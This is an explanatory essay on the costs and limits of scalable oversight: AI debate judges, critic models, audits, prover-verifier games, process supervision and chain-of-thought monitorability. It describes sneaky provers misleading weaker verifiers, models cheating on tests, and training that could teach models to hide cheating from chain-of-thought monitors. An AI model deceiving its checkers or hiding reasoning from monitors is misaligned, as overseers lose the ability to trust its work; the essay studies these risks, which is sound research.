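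In his talk, Bowman says the students came in for several hours a week over several months. As an illustration, if all nineteen participants had spent three hours a week for six months, the total would be almost 1,500 hours, or about 3.6 hours per session. Much of that time presumably went on reading stories and writing arguments, which AI debaters would do instead. But the judges also needed practice. They were shown the correct answer after every debate, so a lab can't train judges this way on questions whose answers nobody knows. Even with this training, judges differed in skill, and the two best were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. According to Bowman, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

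Julian Michael, who led the study, said in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that models weren't yet very good at judging or debating. He said a competitive result would therefore probably need many people in the loop and as much investment as labs put into RLHF.

Models have improved a lot since then. A larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, directly compares 507 human participants with several AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates over claims about ten little-known scientific and technological topics. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing a single adviser didn't help.

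The AI judges mostly gained less, and some got worse. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Even after its drop, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were, because it already knew a lot about the topics. A lab that only wanted accurate verdicts on these claims would therefore choose the stronger AI judges.

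For training, it matters more whether a judge can be talked out of a false belief. The researchers gave some AI judges a false belief in their instructions. After debates, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 with such a belief fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. A written instruction is an artificial way to give a model a false belief, since the model may stick to the belief because it was instructed to. Still, the result gives little reason to expect debate to correct an AI judge that is already mistaken.

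Adding judges helped human panels but made little difference to AI panels. When the researchers combined several people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Expanding AI panels from three judges to seven produced no significant improvement. Judgments people made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments. But only 27.6% of judgments were that confident, so a lab that kept only those would pay about 3.6 times as much for each verdict it used, and a quarter of those verdicts would still be wrong.

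Human judges can also be swayed by how an argument is presented. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in debates about four detective stories to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement. Different versions used more jargon, were longer, contained logical fallacies or relied on a first impression. Across 369 participants, these changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. The true effect could plausibly be between 3 and 14 points, and the study was too small to show which changes worked.

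The experiment may exaggerate the danger somewhat, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models. But a debater trained to win would search much harder for such tricks. The selection also suggests that people and AI judges share some weaknesses, in which case human verdicts would be a poor check on AI verdicts. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines how far debate can go without a fixed format.

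### What a critic adds

A lab can also keep its human reviewers and give them better tools. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write comments on faulty code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and look things up. They typically spent about fifty minutes on each review, which would cost about $42 at $50 an hour.

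CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs planted in code for the study than human contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its reviews to the contractors' 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poorer results mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They thought some people could surely beat the model, but OpenAI was using these contractors' labels in production. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

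Contractors were still useful because CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. When they started from its draft, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, included fewer false reports, and were more thorough than those the contractors wrote without it. A critic model can therefore make an hour of review much more productive, but the lab still has to pay the reviewers.

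Building the critic took a lot of human work too. Contractors spent months inserting subtle bugs into model-written code and rating comments on the code. To make the bugs hard to find, OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries. By a rough extrapolation, matching the critic's performance with a larger model that lacked this training would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute, so the targeted human work was well worth its cost to OpenAI.

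### Checking the judge

AI feedback makes verdicts much cheaper to produce, but it reduces the cost of checking them much less. The strongest argument that it settles the cost objection is that if a verdict costs 8 cents instead of $100, nobody will reject debate because of the judges' wages. However, at some point a person still has to compare the AI judge with something more reliable.

The usual way to do this is an audit, in which experts slowly recheck a random sample of verdicts. If the AI judge is wrong with probability p, the chance that n checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below p, the lab needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

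n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

About 300 checks without an error therefore bound the error rate below 1%, and about 30,000 bound it below 0.01%. If one check finds an error, the lab needs about 470 checks to support the 1% bound. At forty minutes per check and $150 an hour, 300 checks take 200 hours and cost $30,000. Doing 30,000 checks takes 20,000 hours, or about ten engineers working for a year, and costs $3 million.

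The acceptable error rate depends on the kind of error. With a million verdicts, an error rate just below 1% produces almost 10,000 wrong rewards. These matter little if they are random. But if they all reward the same flaw, training makes that flaw more common, so an error rate that starts at 1% may be much higher a week later. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares this to paying an expert according to how good the work looks to a non-expert.

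An audit goes out of date as the model improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a study by Engels and colleagues (2025), which tested oversight in four games and found that every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. If the lab repeats the audit twenty times during a run, the total cost is $600,000 with 300 checks per audit and $60 million with 30,000.

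All of this assumes that the auditors recognise an error when they see one. If they catch only a fraction d of the errors in their sample, 300 clean checks show only that p × d is below 1%, so p could be as high as 1% / d. In the NYU study, dishonest human advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time. Auditors deceived equally often would have d = 0.6, which would raise the bound to about 1.7%. With d = 0.1, the bound would be 10%. If the auditors can't judge the work at all, d is zero and a clean audit gives no information about the error rate, however many verdicts it covers.

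Giving auditors more time doesn't always help. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people research an AI system's answers online. Afterwards, the people were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who sets out to check an answer can easily end up collecting reasons to believe it. However, the experiment tested only simple procedures, and a trained auditor with a debate to read may do better.

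A lab can estimate d by planting errors, as OpenAI's contractors did. If auditors catch 80 of 100 planted bugs, the lab can use d = 0.8 for bugs like those. The theoretical guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly require the user to supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Planted bugs can help set these limits for ordinary code, but not for errors that no person would think of planting. Those errors matter most once models do work beyond their auditors' understanding.

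### The human work that remains

With AI feedback, labs still have to pay for rubric writing, expert audits and checks on hard cases, where AI judges disagree or report low confidence. Sending hard cases to an expert is a sensible use of the expert's time, but it can't replace random audits, because judges that share a blind spot will agree with each other and report high confidence. The table shows how much human work each task might take for one million verdicts.

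| Human work (illustrative, at $150 an hour) | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer judges every debate | 667,000 | $100 million |
| Writing 2,000 rubrics at three hours each | 6,000 | $0.9 million |
| Twenty audits of 300 verdicts | 4,000 | $0.6 million |
| Expert checks on the hardest 1% of verdicts | 6,700 | $1 million |
| Twenty audits of 30,000 verdicts | 400,000 | $60 million |

With rubrics, small audits and checks on hard cases, the lab needs about 16,700 hours of human work, one-fortieth of what judging everything by hand would take. A frontier lab could find the nine or so engineers needed to do that in a year. If it wants an error rate below 0.01%, the large audits take more than half as many hours as judging everything by hand. The sceptics' objection about the cost of human judges therefore still largely holds for a lab that needs to exclude rare, serious mistakes, but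 not for one that can accept an error rate around 1%.

The people who supply the remaining hours will also be needed for other work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. They found that people were already writing fewer review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects. They propose examining a sample of the work closely, which keeps the overhead modest, but most of the people who can do that well are building the next model.

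A lab that trains with a single AI grader needs the same human audits as a lab that uses debate to know whether its rewards are right, and it saves just as much from cheap AI verdicts. The extra cost of debate is therefore mainly the computing and engineering for a second player. But the lab with the single grader can skip the audits and release sooner, and customers may not notice for some time.

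Debate might also make the audits cheaper. If Bob has already found the four lines that matter, an auditor can check them in a few minutes instead of spending forty on the whole change. CriticGPT's results suggest that people review code more thoroughly with this kind of help. The lab can only rely on this saving if Bob reliably finds the flaws, so it would still have to give some auditors the code without the debate and compare what they find.

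## Does training for checkable answers lower capability?

Auditors can check more answers when each one is easy to check, so a lab might train its model to write answers that a weaker reader can follow. In the best-known experiment, OpenAI's prover-verifier game, this training improved the model's accuracy only about half as much as training on correct answers alone. Later work suggests that much of this loss came from requiring the same text to both solve the problem and be easy to check. An older method, process supervision, improved accuracy by checking the reasoning step by step.

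### OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

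The game was an attempt to raise accuracy and keep the solutions readable. One half of the problems went to the prover and the other half to the verifier, a model with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier studies right and wrong solutions by the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, and learns to score the right ones higher.
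2. The prover practises its helpful and sneaky roles against this verifier, until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

Both models then go back to their original weights. Only the collection of solutions carries over, so the next verifier trains on the latest misleading solutions. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is right, but the mistake is in reading the question, which is harder to spot.

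The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the provers were weak and hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" also tested whether people benefited. It used almost 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well as they had with the starting model's solutions, but no better. So the game preserved the readability that ordinary training reduces. In a pilot with ten people, participants got worse at judging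 the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

The helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as a model trained on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80% respectively, which would put the starting model near 40%.

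A loss of this size matters even to a customer who cares only about reliability, because a less accurate model makes more mistakes for people to catch. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and a checker approves every correct solution. A model with 80% accuracy produces 20 wrong solutions. If the checker misses half of them, it approves 10 wrong solutions and 80 right ones, so 11% of the approved solutions are wrong. A more legible model with 60% accuracy produces 40 wrong solutions. If the checker misses only a quarter of them, it approves 10 wrong solutions and 60 right ones, so 14% of the approved solutions are wrong. The checker would have to miss less than about 19% of the legible model's wrong solutions for that model's approved solutions to be more reliable. Legibility is worth more if a model might hide faults on purpose, because its accuracy on ordinary problems is then a poor guide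 to how often it will try to.

### One text with two purposes

The prover used the same text to work out its answer and to explain it. A language model reasons better when it can write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. If training removes every step that a much smaller model can't follow, it may remove some that the larger model needs to reach the answer.

The reward made this conflict sharper. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. In the helpful role, the prover earned

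- V′ for a right solution with an above-average score,
- −V′ for a wrong solution with an above-average score,
- −1 for any other solution, right or wrong.

A correct solution that the verifier scored 0.3 below average earned the prover −1, while a wrong one scored 0.3 above average earned −0.3. The prover was penalized less for a fairly convincing mistake than for a correct solution that the verifier found confusing.

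Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule deliberately. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but with that reward the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from using a rule that did make the verifier harder to fool.

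Another part of the lost accuracy may come from the experiment's design. The helpful and sneaky provers were one model with different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, possibly because training the sneaky role changed the weights they shared. Kirchner and colleagues say that their measurement of the trade-off may be too pessimistic, and that a second model could turn the first one's working into a legible solution. On the other hand, they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were still readable. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop, but a lab might find a good stopping point by trial and error, which would make correctness-only training a stronger alternative to the game.

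### A separate explainer

Kim and Lee built the two-model version. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier and is penalised if it changes the final answer. A sneaky translator, which is given the true answer so that it can avoid it, tries to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove that at the game's equilibrium the translator always keeps the solver's answer and no wrong solution fools the verifier. Ordinary training may not reach that equilibrium, so they also tested the method on grade-school maths problems.

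| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost none of the solver's accuracy. The ordinary game kept only about a quarter of the solver's gain, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment.

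This result shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They observed that the translations got shorter and more structured over the rounds, and that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. The solver and translator were versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

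They concede that the ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. If that was the main cause, a lab might not need a second model. Current reasoning models already think at length before they answer, so a lab could leave the thinking alone and train only the final answer to be checkable.

A translator also adds compute. If its version is as long as the solver's, the system writes twice as many tokens, although a lab could run the translator only on work that someone will check.

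It is harder to see how the method would apply to the login change. In a maths problem, a program can compare two final numbers to confirm that the translator kept the answer, but the product of the login change is the code itself. If the translator rewrites all 15,000 lines in a plainer style, the lab has to check that the new code does the same thing, and may lose the faster design. If the translator writes a commentary instead, the code keeps its speed, but the commentary could leave out the mobile app. Someone would then have to check it against the code, which is the problem the lab started with.

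### Rewarding the steps instead of the result

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the result. The best-known comparison is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. They paid people to mark each step in solutions to competition maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They collected nearly 1.1 million labels and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions.

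A reward model learned to predict these labels. To score a whole solution, it multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a ten-step solution with a probability of 0.95 at every step would score 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A second reward model, used for comparison, learned only from whether each solution reached the right answer, which a program could check.

The team tested process and outcome supervision by having a GPT-4 model write many solutions to each problem and letting the reward model choose one. With process supervision, the chosen solution was right for 78.2% of a set of 500 problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. On 234 questions from recent school science exams and maths competitions, which the model could not have seen, process supervision scored 72.9%,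 outcome supervision 63.8%, and taking the most common answer 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which could have explained the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models that all learned from the same solutions, using their best reward model in place of the human labellers. Process supervision still performed better. They attribute this to step labels showing where a mistake is, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there is one. Outcome supervision also rewards solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

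Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax, because the method they considered safer also performed better. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier found the two methods about equally accurate on grade-school maths, but Lightman and colleagues thought that study had used too little feedback to reveal the difference.

The claim of a negative tax applies to performance but not to development, since the step labels took human work and the outcome labels did not. It also applies only to choosing between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't measure whether rewarding steps would make a model reason better.

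### Why reasoning models learn from outcomes

Reasoning models from 2024 onward seem to have learned mostly from outcomes. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1-Zero with fixed scoring rules. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives a similar account of the company's own models, in which reinforcement learning searches for whatever reasoning leads to a high-scoring final answer and does not penalize the reasoning itself.

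A step-level reward model has to keep working while another model trains against it, and DeepSeek's learned reward models failed at this. A program that compares a final number with the known answer is much harder to exploit, and it costs almost nothing to run on millions of rollouts. Labellers' wages are probably a smaller obstacle to using step-level reward models. As an illustration, if each label took thirty seconds, 1.1 million labels would take about 9,200 hours and cost $460,000 at $50 an hour, which a frontier lab can easily afford.

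Step labels also suit the output of reasoning models badly, because these models try an idea, abandon it when it fails and start again. A method that stops at the first mistake would treat a useful dead end as a failure. Multiplying the step scores is also a problem, because 500 steps with a probability of 0.99 each give a product below 0.01. A lab could use the lowest step score instead, which Lightman and colleagues also tried, but it would still have to decide what counts as a step, which DeepSeek found difficult.

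These difficulties explain why a lab would prefer outcome rewards where it has known answers, as in mathematics and much of coding. They are a weaker reason to use outcome rewards on work such as the login change, where the tests pass but the result is still wrong.

### The price of readable reasoning

Rewarding individual steps could also teach a model to leave signs of cheating out of its chain of thought, where OpenAI's monitors look for them. OpenAI hid the reasoning from the judge model in deliberative alignment to avoid the same risk. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct optimisation pressure on chains of thought. Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that rewarding a reasoning process which people endorse was inherently safer. A lab that follows OpenAI's later policy gives up any accuracy that rewarding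 steps might have added.

OpenAI measures what it calls monitorability, the ability of a monitor to predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. The score, which Guan, Wang and colleagues set out in *Monitoring Monitorability*, is

true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. On average across OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

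To see how model size affects this, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by up to about a hundredfold, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, probably because more of its thinking had to appear in writing. A lab that uses the smaller model this way spends more compute on each answer and accepts a small loss of capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. For example, if the small model needs a tenth of the compute per token but writes twenty times as many tokens, each answer takes twice the compute.

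Unlike the legibility tax, this tax applies at deployment, so a lab can choose to accept it only for risky jobs. A lab can also ask a model follow-up questions about a suspicious answer and monitor the reasoning behind the replies, which uses extra compute only for the answers it questions. In preliminary tests, this improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned briefly. The comparison of model sizes is fairly rough, because OpenAI trained each model only once, measured capability on tasks similar to those in training, and did not count how much longer users would wait.

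OpenAI also found that monitorability did not fall materially during two of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. This finding and the 2024 experiment, in which rewarding only the final answer made solutions unintelligible, can both be true because the studies tested different readers on different tasks. In 2024, people had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. In the later study, the reader was usually GPT-5 Thinking, which had plenty of time to reason and was looking for one specific kind of behaviour.

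Training only the final answer to be checkable may also change the chain of thought. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several suspected causes of lost monitorability, including that the same model writes both the graded answer and the reasoning behind it. A habit that earns reward in the answer can spread to the reasoning. Kim and Lee's translator would avoid this risk because the solver's weights stay fixed while the translator learns.

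### When the tax is positive, zero or negative

Training for checkable answers is most likely to lower capability when a model has to solve the problem and satisfy a weaker reader in the same text, as in OpenAI's prover-verifier game. It should also lower capability when the work has to be simpler for the reader to follow it, as when a model has to give up a fast but complicated design for login code. Using a separate model to explain the work can't prevent this second kind of loss, because the complexity is in the work itself.

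Training a model to give checkable answers can lower accuracy by close to zero if the model finds its answer first and the explanation can't change it. Kim and Lee's experiment meets this condition, but it requires a second model and more compute. Letting one model reason before it writes might achieve the same result with less compute, provided that training the answer doesn't damage the reasoning.

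Training for checkable answers can raise capability (a negative tax) only if the extra checking gives the model or its grader information that the ordinary reward lacks. Step labels did this in 2023 by locating mistakes and exposing correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. The advantage shrinks when a lab has a reliable automatic grader and enough compute to learn from millions of outcomes. It could return on tasks without such a grader, where checkable answers would also help the lab reward the model more accurately, but none of these experiments tested that.

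None of these studies measures the legibility tax on a current frontier model. The largest test used GPT-4-family models and grade-school maths, and OpenAI's monitorability results are about choosing between models of different sizes, not about training for checkable answers. A lab could measure the tax by training two copies of a current model on the same coding tasks, only one of them with a legibility reward. It could then plant bugs in both copies' work and time how long engineers take to find them.

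## Do labs keep only the methods that also improve their models?

Labs mostly keep the oversight methods that also make their models more useful, but there are exceptions, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. According to the selection claim, labs try many methods and keep only the ones that improve the product. If so, the methods in production were selected for usefulness and may not include the safest ones. Suppose a lab tries 20 methods and keeps the five that make its model more useful. If a method's usefulness is unrelated to its safety, the safest of the 20 has a one-in-four chance of being among the five. The chance is higher if safe methods tend to be useful, and lower if they tend to make models less capable.

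The claim that labs keep only the methods that also improve their models differs from the sceptics' premise that labs use the cheapest training method that gives a good enough model. It allows for a lab paying a lot for a method, as long as the model improves. Evidence against it would be a lab keeping a method that it knew made its model less useful. Evidence about dropped methods is scarce because labs rarely publish their failures, though DeepSeek has described its trouble with process reward models.

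### How RLHF spread

RLHF came from alignment research and labs now use it widely, but it might not have spread. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, describes the model's losses on public benchmarks as an alignment tax and warns that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

They also tried a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but this lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores. Mixing in the pretraining objective worked much better. With it, the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, but still lagged behind GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

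OpenAI therefore kept a method that made its model worse at some tasks, but those tasks were a small part of what customers used its models for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of that use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The final RLHF training run also took little computing, 1.6% of what went into pretraining GPT-3.

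The safety results were more mixed. When the prompt asked for respectful answers, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic. It followed customers' instructions better, including harmful ones. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. The least toxic model in the comparison had learned only from human demonstrations, and raters liked it least. But its answers may have been very short or degenerate, so it was not necessarily a usable alternative.

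*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the leading labs all adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, probably not out of concern about catastrophic risk. The InstructGPT results fit that explanation. A commenter objected that raters can reward answers for being harmless as well as for being helpful, and that a model would probably become more useful to its users if the lab told raters to ignore harm. On this view, usefulness explains why labs use RLHF but not why they also use it to make models refuse some requests.

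### DeepSeek's proof checker

A lab will also build a much more elaborate training method than RLHF if it needs one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, using a scheme close to a prover-verifier game.

DeepSeek tried this because it wanted models that were better at proofs, and that required a grader that could follow an argument. Rewarding correct final answers had made models very good at competitions where the answer is a number, but many proofs don't end in a number that a program can compare. The reward also goes to right answers reached by bad reasoning, and models trained this way often declared invalid proofs valid.

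The scheme has three roles:

- **The verifier** reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal error. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own score and s is the expert's.
- **The meta-verifier** checks the verifier, which could otherwise earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. It judges whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier, which had supplied part of the reward, also measured the improvement.
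- **The generator** writes a proof and then assesses it in the same way as the verifier.

If both parts are in the right format, the generator's reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. A generator that writes a fatally flawed proof and admits it can earn 0.24, but if it claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. However, this incentive depends on the verifier finding the flaw. If the verifier misses it and gives the proof a 1, the generator can earn the full reward by claiming the proof is perfect, and only 0.76 by admitting that it fails.

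As the generator improved, the verifier began to miss faults on a single reading. DeepSeek then ran the verifier many times on each proof, used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported, and trained the verifier on the results. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely, and in quality checks they agreed well with experts' judgements. A proof got the top label if no run found a genuine fault, so a faulty proof would have counted as correct if every run missed its faults.

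The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed the final proofs. To get these results, the system started with 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times, a total of 4,096 checks before it began refining the best ones.

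DeepSeek's scheme weakens the technical version of the sceptics' argument, because DeepSeek did train several interacting roles when doing so improved the model. The scheme also fits the claim that labs keep only the methods that improve their models. DeepSeek kept a verifier that learns from the generator's latest work, but it had no sneaky prover, and its verifier was not much weaker than the generator. The final model did both jobs. A sneaky prover and a weak verifier are useful if a model might mislead its overseers, but DeepSeek could succeed at mathematics without them.

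This method also suits proofs unusually well, because everything a reader needs to judge a proof should be on the page. The login change, however, can look flawless and still be unsafe because of how the mobile app works.

### Methods that labs keep at a cost

Refusal training is the clearest counterexample to the claim that labs keep only the methods that also improve their models. A model that refuses to help write malware is less useful to the person who asked, and ordinary users often complain about refusals too. OpenAI's safe-completions method gives a risky answer less reward than a safer, less helpful one. Labs presumably accept the loss of usefulness because harmful answers can lead to bad publicity, legal trouble and lost customers. A lab can therefore have self-interested reasons to keep a method that doesn't make its model more capable.

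OpenAI's policy of not rewarding the chain of thought is another possible counterexample, though the company hasn't always kept to it. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence on whether this had damaged monitorability. A lab can easily miss this kind of mistake, because a model whose reasoning has become less honest may score just as well on capability tests.

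*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) supports this concern. In the small reasoning models it studied, the relationship between capability and monitorability was weak and varied by model and subject. Better performance in mathematics went with more monitorable reasoning in one model and less monitorable reasoning in another. A lab that selects training methods by performance alone therefore can't rely on getting monitorable reasoning as well.

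OpenAI has also accepted delays and extra computing for safety. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says that such measures may now require substantial computing and slower training cycles.

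Monitoring is a lasting expense that doesn't make a model more capable, so it counts against the broadest form of the claim that labs keep only methods that also improve their models. It is weaker evidence about training methods. In both 2026 cases, OpenAI acted after seeing models do things it didn't want. It would be more accurate to say that labs keep methods whose benefits they can see, such as a better product or fewer visible failures.

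### The case for a negative alignment tax

Optimists see this selection as an opportunity, because labs will adopt a safety method that also improves capabilities (one with a "negative alignment tax") even without altruism, regulation or agreement. *The case for a negative alignment tax* therefore argues that researchers should look for such methods. In its best case, a method would remove the risk of catastrophe and improve capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it. The post also reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive.

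The post's main evidence is RLHF. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. A lab that had tried the method only on small models might have dropped it. Labs could drop debate for the same reason if its drawbacks also shrink as models grow, although nobody has shown that they do.

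The post also attributes the safety of OpenAI's o1 to rewarding each step of its reasoning, but this example is weaker because it conflicts with OpenAI's later account of how it trained the model.

Commenters on the post also questioned how a lab should measure the tax. A method that improves a model can still have a positive tax compared with the best use of the money. For example, if $10 million spent on alignment improves a model slightly, but spending it on more training would improve it a lot, the lab loses by choosing alignment. Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average and still leave safe systems harder to build than dangerous ones.

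Debate may also improve a lab's models, since it beat the simple grader in Google DeepMind's experiment. But training on the correct answers worked better still, so a lab that has those answers would use them. Debate has an advantage over that method only on tasks where the lab doesn't have the answers and so can't directly measure the improvement.

### What usefulness tests miss

The strongest objection to the optimists' plan is that labs measure usefulness on tasks with answers people can check, while scalable oversight is meant for tasks where nobody can do so reliably. Suppose a lab trains one model with a simple grader and another with debate. The models score equally well on checkable tasks, which make up 80% of their work, but the lab can't reliably compare them on the other 20%.

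| Training method (illustrative) | Right on checkable tasks | Right on other tasks | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grader | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Debate | 90% | 85% | 89% |

The lab sees only the first column of results. Since the two methods look equally good and the simple grader costs less, the lab chooses the simple grader and gets the worse model. A larger test set wouldn't help if it contained only checkable tasks. If debate scored even one point lower on those tasks, the lab would have a reason to reject it regardless of cost.

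*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* similarly compares capabilities research with alignment research. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm to see how it behaves, so they rely on indirect measures such as honesty tests. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a lab that trusts a misleading safety test may deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices. If several tests share a flaw, passing all of them is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

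A lab can partly get around this by using tasks with known answers, hiding those answers from the grader during training, and then using them to compare the finished models, as DeepMind did. The comparison is informative only if the tasks resemble the work that nobody can check, but it would let the lab measure whether models trained with debate perform better on them.

### Alignment inside the main training run

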